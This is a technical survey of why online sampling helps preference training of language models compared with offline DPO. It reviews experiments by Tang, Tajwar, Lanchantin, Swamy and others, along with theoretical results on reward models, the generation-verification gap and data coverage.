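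This happens even though both versions minimise the same loss, because they train on different data. The offline policy trains on the same pairs repeatedly, so it can gradually learn to rank them. The online policy trains on new pairs at every step, and as it learns to favour one kind of response, it generates more of them and the comparisons change. It never becomes good at ranking any fixed dataset, but each update moves probability between responses that it was likely to generate.

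Offline training improves the policy's writing less directly than on-policy training does. In these experiments, every method made the preferred responses in the original dataset less likely, and offline training lowered their likelihood the most. The offline policy got better at ranking mainly because the likelihood of the rejected responses fell even further.

Tang and colleagues also tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly as policies got larger. The gap between online training and training on shuffled data closed much faster on two of the three tasks in this test, so larger models may depend less on seeing responses at the right time. All of the models were from the T5 family, which was already several years old in 2024, and Tang and colleagues acknowledged that stronger models might behave differently.

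### When samples need to be fresh

Tajwar and colleagues studied the effect of fresh samples by varying how often an online method sampled. Every gradient step used 64 rollouts, but they changed how many the policy generated at a time. When it generated 64, every step used samples from the current policy. When it generated 256, it took four steps before sampling again, so the last step used samples that were three updates old. They used each rollout only once, which separated the effect of staleness from the effect of training repeatedly on the same samples.

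In three artificial tasks, the true reward depended only on response length. A reward model learned each task from preference pairs, and PPO then trained the policy against that model.

| Task | Best response | How often the starting model writes it | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Rarely | Similar to the starting model's responses | Faster learning and shorter responses |
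| Mode Length | Close to the average length | Often | Similar to the starting model's responses | Very little |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Rarely | Mostly much shorter than the starting model's responses | Large, with wider gaps in reward than in Min Length |

In Min Length, PPO learned faster and reached shorter responses when it sampled 64 or 128 rollouts at a time than when it sampled 192 or 256. In Mode Length, the settings finished at almost the same level. Fresher samples helped most in the third task, Skew Length. Tajwar and colleagues had cut short 95% of the responses in its preference data, so the policy had to move a long way from its usual lengths. REINFORCE and a method that fine-tunes on reward-weighted samples showed broadly the same pattern across the three tasks, apart from some unstable runs.

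The three beach summaries show why fresh samples help more when the best summary is rare. The best one, C, has an 8% chance of appearing in a batch sampled before one exact update and a 73% chance in a batch sampled after it. The policy writes A 90% of the time, so if A were the best summary instead, almost every batch would include it from the start, and old samples would be nearly as useful as new ones.

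Tajwar and colleagues also tested a simpler problem where each response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Stale samples slowed learning much more when the best strings were rare under the starting policy than when they were common. Reward model errors can't explain the difference, because the policy received the true reward.

The results also held in a more realistic setting. With prompts from the AlpacaFarm benchmark and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, less frequent sampling led to lower scores from a gold reward model. The researchers suggest that most preference training resembles Min Length more than Mode Length, because labellers tend to prefer responses much longer than those the starting model usually writes.

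These experiments don't measure how much DPO loses, because every version kept sampling throughout training. DPO's responses can be thousands of updates old, not just three. The results also need not conflict with the finding that a small amount of shuffling was harmless, because Tajwar and colleagues tracked progress per gradient step, while Tang and colleagues measured quality at a given KL divergence. Slightly stale samples could make a policy learn more slowly without making it worse at the same KL divergence.

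### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Lanchantin and colleagues found a clear advantage for online training with a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. They compared DPO on responses the starting model wrote before training with DPO on fresh responses at every step. For chat, the same 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled both kinds of response, and for maths, a program checked the answers.

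| Test | Starting model | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate with GPT-4 as judge | 27.3% | 53.2% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Arena-Hard, score with GPT-4o as judge | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Math500, accuracy | 47.4% | 53.7% | 58.7% | 58.1% |

Offline DPO improved the model on all three tests, but only about half as much as online DPO. This supports the main result of Tang and colleagues with a much stronger model and with DPO instead of IPO. It also addresses a possible objection to the earlier comparisons, that the offline responses came from the wrong model. Here the starting model generated them, so the main difference was that they went out of date as training continued.

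Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and neither was better on every test. The older claim that PPO beats DPO therefore needs some revision. At least in these experiments, fresh samples improved the model more than the choice between DPO's loss and a policy gradient did.

Some of the improvement in chat may come from length, since the reward model gave long answers higher scores and responses grew longer during online training. AlpacaEval's win rates correct for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues also accounted for it when choosing which version of each model to test. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and it can't explain the maths results.

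Results are more mixed for smaller models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's maths problems, keeping the software and training settings the same across methods as far as possible. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO reached 34.0% accuracy and an online version of GRPO reached 32.5%. With 1.5 billion parameters, online GRPO reached 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also beat DPO at this size and came fairly close to online GRPO, with 54.4%.

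The online advantage disappeared when Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems not used in training. All five methods in that test scored within 0.54 percentage points of one another. Li suggests that the choice of method mattered mostly for producing answers in the format that GSM8K expects. If so, the 8.9-point lead doesn't mean online training made the model much better at reasoning.

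Online methods also failed more severely. CISPO, another version of GRPO, reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.2% to 5.2%. By contrast, Li tried 19 alternative offline losses and found none significantly better than standard DPO and only one significantly worse. Changing DPO's loss therefore seems to help less than changing its data, at least on this task. Offline DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, but Li ran the online methods only on the two smallest models, so there is no online result to compare it with.

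Some developers train offline when each rollout is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, where online training would require repeated interaction with outside tools. A supervised model made several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them. The developers then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. All the attempts came from the starting model, and this property of the data helped most in the offline experiments of Tang and colleagues.

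Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) make the strongest recent case for offline training in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They first reproduced the usual gap on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Three rounds of DPO, with new responses in each round, beat offline DPO from the same initial preference pairs. But the three-round version also used a separate preference model to label the new responses, and they argue that this model accounts for a substantial part of the advantage.

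They therefore added a preference model to offline DPO without generating any new responses. For each pair, the preference model estimates the probability that B is better than A, such as 73%, and the policy learns to match that probability instead of learning only that B won. In their tests, this method performed about as well as DPO in rounds and took about 42% less training time.

This is good evidence that offline training can catch up with a method that samples new responses only three times in total. It is weaker evidence about fully online training, which samples new responses at every step. A separate preference model also can't fully explain the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. The same reward model labeled the training data for their offline and online chat models, and the offline one still finished almost 30 points behind on AlpacaEval.

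## Why would new samples help if no new human labels are added?

A fixed reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that DPO can use directly, so it is puzzling that generating thousands of new responses and scoring them with that model should produce a better policy.

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the puzzle precise. It states that processing data can't increase how much the data reveal about something else. Let H stand for what people prefer, D for the labelled pairs, r̂ for the reward model and S for the scored rollouts. Each depends on H only through the one before it, so

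I(H; S) ≤ I(H; r̂) ≤ I(H; D)

where I(H; D) is the mutual information, or how much knowing D reduces the uncertainty about H. If labellers have only compared A with B, the reward model's score for C must come from those comparisons and from what the network already knew after pre-training. A policy trained with DPO can draw on both of these too.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues start from this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They add that RLHF doesn't strictly need samples even to use the reward model, because with unlimited computing power one could calculate the best policy from the scores of all possible responses. Language models have far too many possible responses for that. The inequality applies to the amount of information, not to the computation needed to extract it. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding that move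 can take an enormous amount of computation.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that RLHF and direct training on the pairs produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The simplest version of their theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for high entropy. It compares "global" and "local" reward models. A global reward model takes a whole response and outputs one number, as in RLHF. A local reward model is a policy whose reward for a response is the log-probability it assigns to that response. DPO without a reference policy would train a local reward model.

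The theorem assumes exact optimisation, meaning that every stage of training finds the best possible solution. It also assumes that the two kinds of reward model match one to one, so that each can represent every reward function that the other can. Both fit the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so they must arrive at the same rewards:

r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x)

Here r̂ is the global reward model and π̂ is the directly trained policy. The reinforcement learning stage then maximizes average reward plus entropy, and the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂(x, y)). Substituting log π̂ for r̂ makes that policy equal to π̂, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training already found. In another version of the theorem, which restores the reference policy, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, provided the network can represent the policies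 that best fit the pairs.

These results hold for any number of pairs and any choice of responses. But several solutions can fit the pairs equally well, as in the beach example when nobody has seen C. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that both methods have the same set of solutions, and two real training runs can still reach different ones.

Swamy and colleagues also found a case where sampling provably does nothing, because new samples can only help if something separates the good ones from the bad. In a method called SPIN, each pair consists of a human-written response, which always wins, and a sample from the current policy, which always loses. They prove that the average update in a simplified version of SPIN is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. Every sample gets the same label, so their effects cancel out, just as adding a constant to every reward leaves the average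 policy gradient unchanged.

### The same human labels, with and without a reward model

In practice, the two routes do not produce equally good policies. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 of OpenAI's comparisons between Reddit summaries. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so badly tuned PPO could not affect the result.

The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. For the online version, the researchers first trained a reward model on those pairs, starting from the same supervised model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked. Both versions used the same settings and number of gradient steps. The researchers also tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored much higher than in earlier papers.

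With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and this lead held as the researchers reduced the dataset to smaller and smaller fractions. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO improved the policy more than a second pass over the human pairs did. The improvement also appeared in a measure that did not involve GPT-4o, based on how well the policy fitted the human data and how close it stayed to the reference policy.

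The experiment is "online" only in a limited sense. The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training began, so they were on-policy only at the first step. The experiment therefore tests the value of combining a reward model with one set of the policy's own samples, not the value of continuous sampling.

### Five explanations and their tests

New samples may help because feedback is more useful on responses that the policy is likely to write. Tang and colleagues reached this conclusion after ruling out several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues reject it, mainly on the grounds that the new samples contain no new information about preferences. That objection shows only that an optimiser with unlimited computing power could do without the samples, so it is not decisive.

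Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy when the dataset covers too few responses. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But both versions in their experiment used the same form of regularisation, and earlier researchers had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap.

Online training might also make optimisation easier, though one experiment did not support this explanation. Redundant data can reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier even if the original ones already determine the answer. If online training helps in this way, more samples labelled by the reward model should help further. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training data by adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning dataset, the win rate barely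 changed.

*Policy Optimization in RLHF*, by contrast, reports a benefit from additional prompts. It uses synthetic problems to compare DPO with two methods that train a separate reward model. One also trains on the policy's own responses, and the other adds new prompts without preference labels. The version with new prompts performed best, even when the policy started with a good representation of the problem. The paper attributes this to the reward model's ability to generalise beyond the labelled pairs. Swamy and colleagues may have seen little benefit because their dataset already contained many Reddit posts, so more of them added little variety.

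Reward models might instead help because they can learn from a wider range of data than policies can. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn from any comparison between a path that reaches the goal and one that does not, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. To test this explanation, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human pairs with a narrow dataset, in which the supervised policy wrote both responses and GPT-4o picked the winner. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, so the reward model did not need varied data to be useful.

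But when online DPO started from the supervised policy, it did only about as well as offline DPO on this narrow dataset. Both versions were now training on the supervised policy's samples, which suggests that part of the original lead was due to who wrote the responses. The evidence is not conclusive, because the offline version also had labels directly from GPT-4o, the model that judged the results. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that the gain was small because the 1.4-billion-parameter policy was too limited to benefit much from online training.

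The fifth explanation is that separate reward models are better at judging unfamiliar responses, but Swamy and colleagues found an advantage that was not specific to those responses. They used three kinds of reward model to pick the best of several samples from a policy. The global model picked the best summaries, followed by the local model and then DPO's implicit reward. The three ranked in the same order on held-out pairs from the original dataset. The global model had learned the original task better, even though all three started from the same network and trained on the same pairs.

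### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. A reader can easily check whether a summary mentions that the bicycle trip is a first date. To write such a summary, the policy has to choose each of up to 53 tokens so that the text includes this fact and makes sense.

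This difference alone would not explain why RLHF does better. If reward models and policies match one to one, finding the right reward model might take as much data as finding the right policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Considerable evidence supports this, though researchers disagree about the reason.

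If both assumptions hold, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the pairs. The second stage then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas DPO searches all policies. In the beach example, many policies fit the comparisons between A and B, including one that writes C 99% of the time. A simple rule, such as one point for every important fact, would give C a definite score, which would rule out most of those policies.

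Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further ideal conditions, RLHF finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the preference pairs. DPO could in principle find the same policy if it searched only that set, but they know of no practical way to restrict its search without first training a reward model.

Shi and colleagues help to explain why a policy is more complicated than a reward model. A policy has to choose each token before the response is complete, so it needs a value for every partial response. For the best policy under the RLHF objective, this value is

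q = β × log( average of exp(r / β) over the reference policy's ways of finishing the response )

In the earlier example, the reference policy continues the opening that mentions cycling to B 90% of the time and to C 10% of the time, and the rewards are 1 for B and 3 for C. The value of the opening is about 1.5 when β is 1 and about 1.9 when β is 0.5. A reward model only has to learn the scores 1 and 3, but a DPO policy has to learn a value for this and every other partial response, and those values also depend on β and on how the reference policy tends to continue.

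Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more preference data than a reward model does. They study two-token responses where the reward depends mainly on k out of d features. With n preference pairs, a reward model's error can fall as k log d / n, but the error of DPO's implicit reward falls only as d / n. If 10 out of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 69 / n and 1,000 / n. The values DPO has to learn depend on the reference policy's probabilities as well as the reward, so they can involve all the features even if the reward depends on only a few.

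The faster rate requires a method that explicitly limits how many features the reward model may use, and that method is hard to compute. A more practical method has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than DPO's when there is enough data. Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety and quality. In that experiment, a separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

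### Tests of the simpler-judge explanation

Some of Swamy and colleagues' results support the idea that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several samples, a model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

Online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging a response is no simpler than writing one. One task used to test this was summarising each post in two words, which takes hardly any planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the summaries for the preference dataset. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

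The other test kept summaries at their usual length but used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. To judge a summary by this metric, a model would need to know the reference summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement over offline DPO. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not yet reached the highest possible score.

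The explanation predicts both results, but other explanations could too. A policy that writes only two words can't move as far from the responses in its dataset, so new samples may matter less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model probably can't label new samples accurately, and poorly labeled samples would be of little use under any theory.

The explanation also predicts that online training's advantage should disappear with unlimited human comparisons, because the policy could then learn directly what to write. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data and did not see the advantage shrink. They argue that even their full dataset was far too small to show the effect, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested. They also expect, but did not test, a larger gap on tasks that require long-range planning, such as extended conversations or agentic work.

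Shi and colleagues show that a separate reward model is not always an advantage. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it avoids the reward model's errors. They reproduced both cases with GPT-2 Large. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

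Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well and online DPO can beat both. But their online DPO receives true preference labels for its new samples, which give it information that a fixed reward model could not provide. The result therefore does not show that sampling helps without new labels.

### Do separate reward models judge better?

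Several studies have compared explicit reward models, which RLHF trains separately, with the implicit rewards of a DPO policy. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% in the worst case.

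The explicit models also performed better when only the prompts or only the responses changed. In one test of new prompts, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In one test of new responses, they were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on responses that Llama 3 models had written to similar prompts. The change of responses is especially relevant to RLHF, where the reward model has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing.

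Tang and colleagues' preference model ranked pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size. They suggest this is because the policy's ranking depends on the probabilities of two whole responses, which may be harder to learn than the preference model's single prediction. Their preference model also had the advantage of reading both responses together, unlike an ordinary reward model.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate, but they reject the explanation that a DPO policy judges badly because it has to learn to write good responses at the same time. They prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ / β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is 7.4.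 A policy that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore rank the answers perfectly and still have less than a one-in-100-million chance of writing a correct one.

An experiment confirmed this using the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on preference pairs, the implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the same Pythia model failed to generate any correct routes itself.

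Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which largely reflects meaning, so raising the score of a summary that says "cycling" tends to raise the score of one that says "biking" too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If "cycling" and "biking" fit in the same place, making one more likely can make the other less likely, even though they mean the same thing.

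One experiment trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so training had made the implicit rewards favour disagreement when the wording changed.

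Their experiments with real preference data had less extreme results. The figures below are averages over six models (1 to 8 billion parameters) trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Explicit reward models were better on ordinary chat responses and when the wording changed, but implicit rewards were better when the subject changed to maths and code (last row). Explicit reward models therefore don't always generalise better to unfamiliar data.

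These findings weaken one part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which is that implicit rewards are less accurate because the network has to learn the more complicated task of writing. Razin and colleagues show that, at least in some cases, the network can learn to judge without learning to write. They accept that the gap between judging and writing may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and suggest that DPO's reliance on wording may also contribute to its worse results.

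### What the sampling itself contributes

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the online pairs removed most of their advantage. Shuffling left the labels unchanged, so a more accurate reward model can't fully explain this drop.

The two sets of results are compatible. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is about which policy should be the target of training, and their proofs assume a perfect optimiser, which would reach the same solution on a fixed dataset regardless of the order of the data. Real training takes small steps from the current policy, and a comparison between two responses that the policy would never generate may do little to improve the responses it does generate. A reward model may therefore provide a better target, while fresh samples help the policy reach it.

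Where shuffling did little harm, as in Chat Arena, the preference model's labels on a suitable set of responses seem to have been enough.

Some experiments have changed the labeller while the policy continued to write new responses. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had completed one round of DPO and trained it for two more rounds on its own samples, labelled by either an explicit reward model or the policy's implicit reward. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward, so new samples helped little without a better labeller.

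Other experiments, like Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO, have kept the labeller the same and changed the responses. *CroCo* (2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the responses. When EuroLLM-9B was trained with DPO on responses from another model, aya-3B, it improved by at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often did not improve at all. Training on its own responses led to wins in 10 of 14 settings. Aya-3B is much smaller, so the quality of its responses might have played a part, but *CroCo* found the effect whichever model supplied the data and attributes it to which model wrote the responses.

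Swamy and colleagues got their 10-to-12-point lead with a single batch of samples, so sampling at every step can't explain it. A good judge may therefore provide much of the benefit of the first few rounds, as the results of Zhang, Zhou and Cai also suggest. The results of Tang and colleagues and of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that continuing to sample adds to that benefit. None of these experiments varied both the quality of the judge and the freshness of the samples, which would be the most direct way to measure how much each contributes.

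## What has been proved about the difference?

Theorists can separate the effect of sampling from that of the judge by assuming that RLHF and DPO have equally accurate rewards, or that every new response gets a perfect label. They can then work out how much data each method needs. Most of the results depend on coverage, which measures how well the responses in the data represent those a policy would write.

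### Coverage

Coverage compares a policy π with the distribution μ that produced the responses in the preference data. The usual coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

so a smaller number means better coverage. Most of the theorems assume that the reference policy wrote the responses, which makes μ the same as π_ref. In the beach example, the reference policy writes C 1% of the time, and the best policy (with β at 0.5) writes it 72% of the time. The coefficient for the best policy is therefore 72.

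This is single-policy coverage, because it concerns only the best policy. Global coverage is stricter because it requires one limit that holds for every policy, including one that always writes the least likely response. For the beach summaries, that limit is 1 / 0.01 = 100. For a language model, it is far larger. If each token in a 50-token response has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the response has probability 10^−150, so the limit must be at least 10^150.

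Local coverage requires a limit on the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.145 or less can write C at most about 10% of the time, so the local coefficient at that divergence is about 10. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coefficient. A policy could raise a response's probability from one in a billion to 1%, making it ten million times as likely, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* therefore treats the limit on the ratio as a separate assumption.

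### Accurate rewards with an infinite penalty

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO's implicit rewards can be almost exactly right on the data while the policy is arbitrarily bad. Xu and colleagues had already found a bad policy that minimised the DPO loss, but their example required one response to always be preferred to another, which implies an infinite difference in reward. The example also put no limit on how wrong the implicit rewards could be.

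The new proof removes both weaknesses. It again uses three responses and a reference policy that gives y3 probability 0. The true rewards are finite, and since only reward differences affect preferences, we can shift the rewards so that the normaliser Z equals 1. The best policy then gives y1 and y2 the probabilities π_ref(y) × exp(r*(y) / β), which add up to 1, and gives y3 probability 0.

Now take a policy whose implicit rewards for y1 and y2 are both too low by a small amount δ:

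β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = r*(y) − δ

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy's probability times exp(−δ/β). The probabilities of y1 and y2 therefore sum to exp(−δ/β), and the remainder goes to y3. With δ at 0.01 and β at 0.1, y3 gets 9.5%. The reference policy gives y3 zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, because both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

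As in Xu and colleagues' example, the penalty is infinite only because the reference probability is exactly zero. If the reference policy wrote y3 once in a billion attempts, y3's 9.5% share would add about 1.75 to the KL divergence, a penalty of only 0.17 points when β is 0.1. The greater danger would then be that y3 is a poor response, since the data contain no information about its quality.

With global coverage, accurate implicit rewards do guarantee a good policy. Let the shortfall be the gap between a policy's value under the RLHF objective, using the true rewards, and the best possible value. Then

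DPO's shortfall ≤ constant × C_global × s

where C_global is the global coefficient and s is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. The proof first shows that the shortfall depends only on reward errors for responses that the best policy or the DPO policy writes. Neither policy writes any response more than C_global times as often as the reference policy does, which limits how much those errors can grow.

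### What a bounded reward model adds

The corresponding result for RLHF is

RLHF's shortfall ≤ constant × C_local × s

where s is now the typical error of the reward model. The local coefficient, C_local, applies only to policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the reference policy, and R′ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. A policy that is optimal for such a reward model can't move further than that, so Song and colleagues need no assumption about more distant policies.

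Their guarantee for RLHF depends on the limit R′. If the reward model could give y3 an infinite score, the RLHF policy would generate only y3, and the same counterexample would apply. They consider an infinite score unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during training.

Sampling matters in this proof only because it lets RLHF measure and penalise KL divergence on the policy's own responses. The proof doesn't require new responses to provide any information about preferences. DPO would have the same guarantee if it excluded every policy beyond the KL limit, which is the idea behind Song and colleagues' method, HyPO.

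For language models, the local coefficient may be little better than the global one. With R′ at 1 and β at 0.1, the KL limit is 20. A policy could raise the response's probability from 10^−150 to about 6% and stay within that limit, so C_local would be at least 6% of 10^150. The formula for the best policy gives a far tighter limit, showing that this policy can't multiply any response's probability by more than exp(2R′/β), or 485 million here. That is still too large for a useful guarantee, but DPO has no equivalent limit.

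### Offline training with less coverage

Some offline methods avoid the need for global coverage by using pessimism, which means treating a response as worse than its estimated reward when the data contain little information about it. An early pessimistic method required a measure of uncertainty that nobody could compute faithfully for a large language model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced a simpler method, χPO, which changes only DPO's implicit reward and has a guarantee under single-policy coverage. *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes DPO's need for coverage of all policies to its lack of pessimism.

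If z is the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), DPO's implicit reward is β × log z, and χPO's is

β × (log z + z)

The extra term heavily penalizes large ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response in a pair keeps its original probability. To give the other a two-point lead, DPO must make it 485 million times as likely, while χPO need only make it about 18 times as likely. The χPO policy therefore stays much closer to responses that the data cover. Unless β is much smaller, the term also limits how much more likely a rare but better response can become.

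Later work has strengthened the guarantees for pessimistic methods. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that a 2023 analysis of offline RLHF with single-policy coverage proved a limit on the shortfall that falls as 1/√n with n preference pairs, and that later researchers improved this to 1/n. A hundred times as much data then reduces the limit a hundredfold instead of tenfold. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) explains that, without pessimism, the known results of this kind either require coverage of all policies or include a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β.

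### When responses share features

The coefficients so far treat every response separately, so comparing A with B provides no information about C. It can if the responses share features. Suppose A, B and C contain zero, one and three important facts, each worth one point, and the policy has a single adjustable weight for the number of facts. Enough comparisons of A with B determine that weight, so DPO would give C its correct share of 72% even though C never appeared in the training pairs.

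Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method made the preferred responses in the data less likely, which was desirable here because the best response became more likely. In a second experiment, each of 500 responses had its own weight, and the pairs covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the data contained no information about their quality.

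### Coverage that improves from round to round

With shared features, theorists can measure coverage by how much the features vary between responses. When there is only one feature, the coefficient is its variance under the best policy divided by its variance under the policy that generated the data. In the beach example, the variance of the number of facts is about 0.17 under the reference policy and 1.40 under the best policy, so the coefficient is 8.5. After one exact step, the policy produces the three summaries 67%, 18% and 15% of the time. The variance is then 1.13 and the coefficient is only 1.2, so new pairs from this policy would provide much more information about the best policy than the original pairs did.

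Kim, Yun and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They analyse online DPO in rounds. Each round uses newly labelled pairs from the current policy, but the loss always uses the original reference policy. The policy has one weight for each fixed feature.

They first prove a lower bound for every method that uses only pairs written by the starting policy. To bring the weights within a distance ε of the best policy's weights, such a method needs at least about

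C_cov / ε²

pairs in the worst case, where C_cov is the worst coefficient for any policy within a distance R of the best one. For online DPO, a total of about

max( R² / ε² , C_cov × log(R / ε) )

pairs is enough, leaving out smaller factors. Here R also limits the size of the weights.

When high precision is the main requirement, the number of samples the online method needs still grows as 1/ε², but C_cov multiplies only a logarithm instead of this term. With C_cov at 10,000, R at 10 and ε at 0.01, the offline formula gives 100 million pairs and the online formula gives one million. Halving ε would quadruple both figures and leave the hundredfold gap unchanged, because poor coverage adds to the online method's sample count mainly in the early rounds. A very poor starting model still requires a very large first batch.

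Kim and colleagues also show that varying the batch size can save samples. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how quickly coverage improves, the batches can shrink as coverage gets better, with one large batch at the end for precision. Another version draws half its pairs from a specially designed distribution. It needs only two rounds, and the number of samples doesn't depend on C_cov. But constructing that distribution requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model.

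Every pair in every round has a new label that reflects the true preferences. The theorem therefore applies to online DPO with a live annotator, and it does not show that PPO with a fixed reward model can learn human preferences faster. Kim and colleagues note that if the annotator is imperfect, the policy will converge to the annotator's preferences. If the annotator is a fixed reward model, online DPO could quickly approach the best policy according to that model, even where the model is wrong about human preferences.

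Some methods train on differences between a reward model's scores instead of on preference labels. These methods can converge faster because scores don't have the randomness of individual choices. The reward model still determines which policy training converges to.

### Networks that can't represent the right answer

More data and better coverage don't help if a network can't represent the true reward or the best policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied this using reward models with d_R features and policies with d_P features. When both can represent the right answer, the errors from having only n preference pairs are roughly

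RLHF: √(d_R / n)  DPO: d_P / (β × n)

With 100 features each and β at 0.1, RLHF and DPO have equal errors at 10,000 pairs. At 1,000 pairs, RLHF's error is 0.32 and DPO's is 1. At a million pairs, RLHF's error is 0.01 and DPO's is 0.001. DPO therefore does better when β is fixed and data is plentiful.

The KL penalty also lowers the true reward that both methods achieve, and this loss grows with β. In this analysis, RLHF can avoid the loss by setting β to zero, but DPO can't because β is in the denominator of its error. With the β that best balances the loss against this error, DPO's error becomes √(d_P / n), and DPO does better than RLHF only if the policy has fewer features than the reward model.

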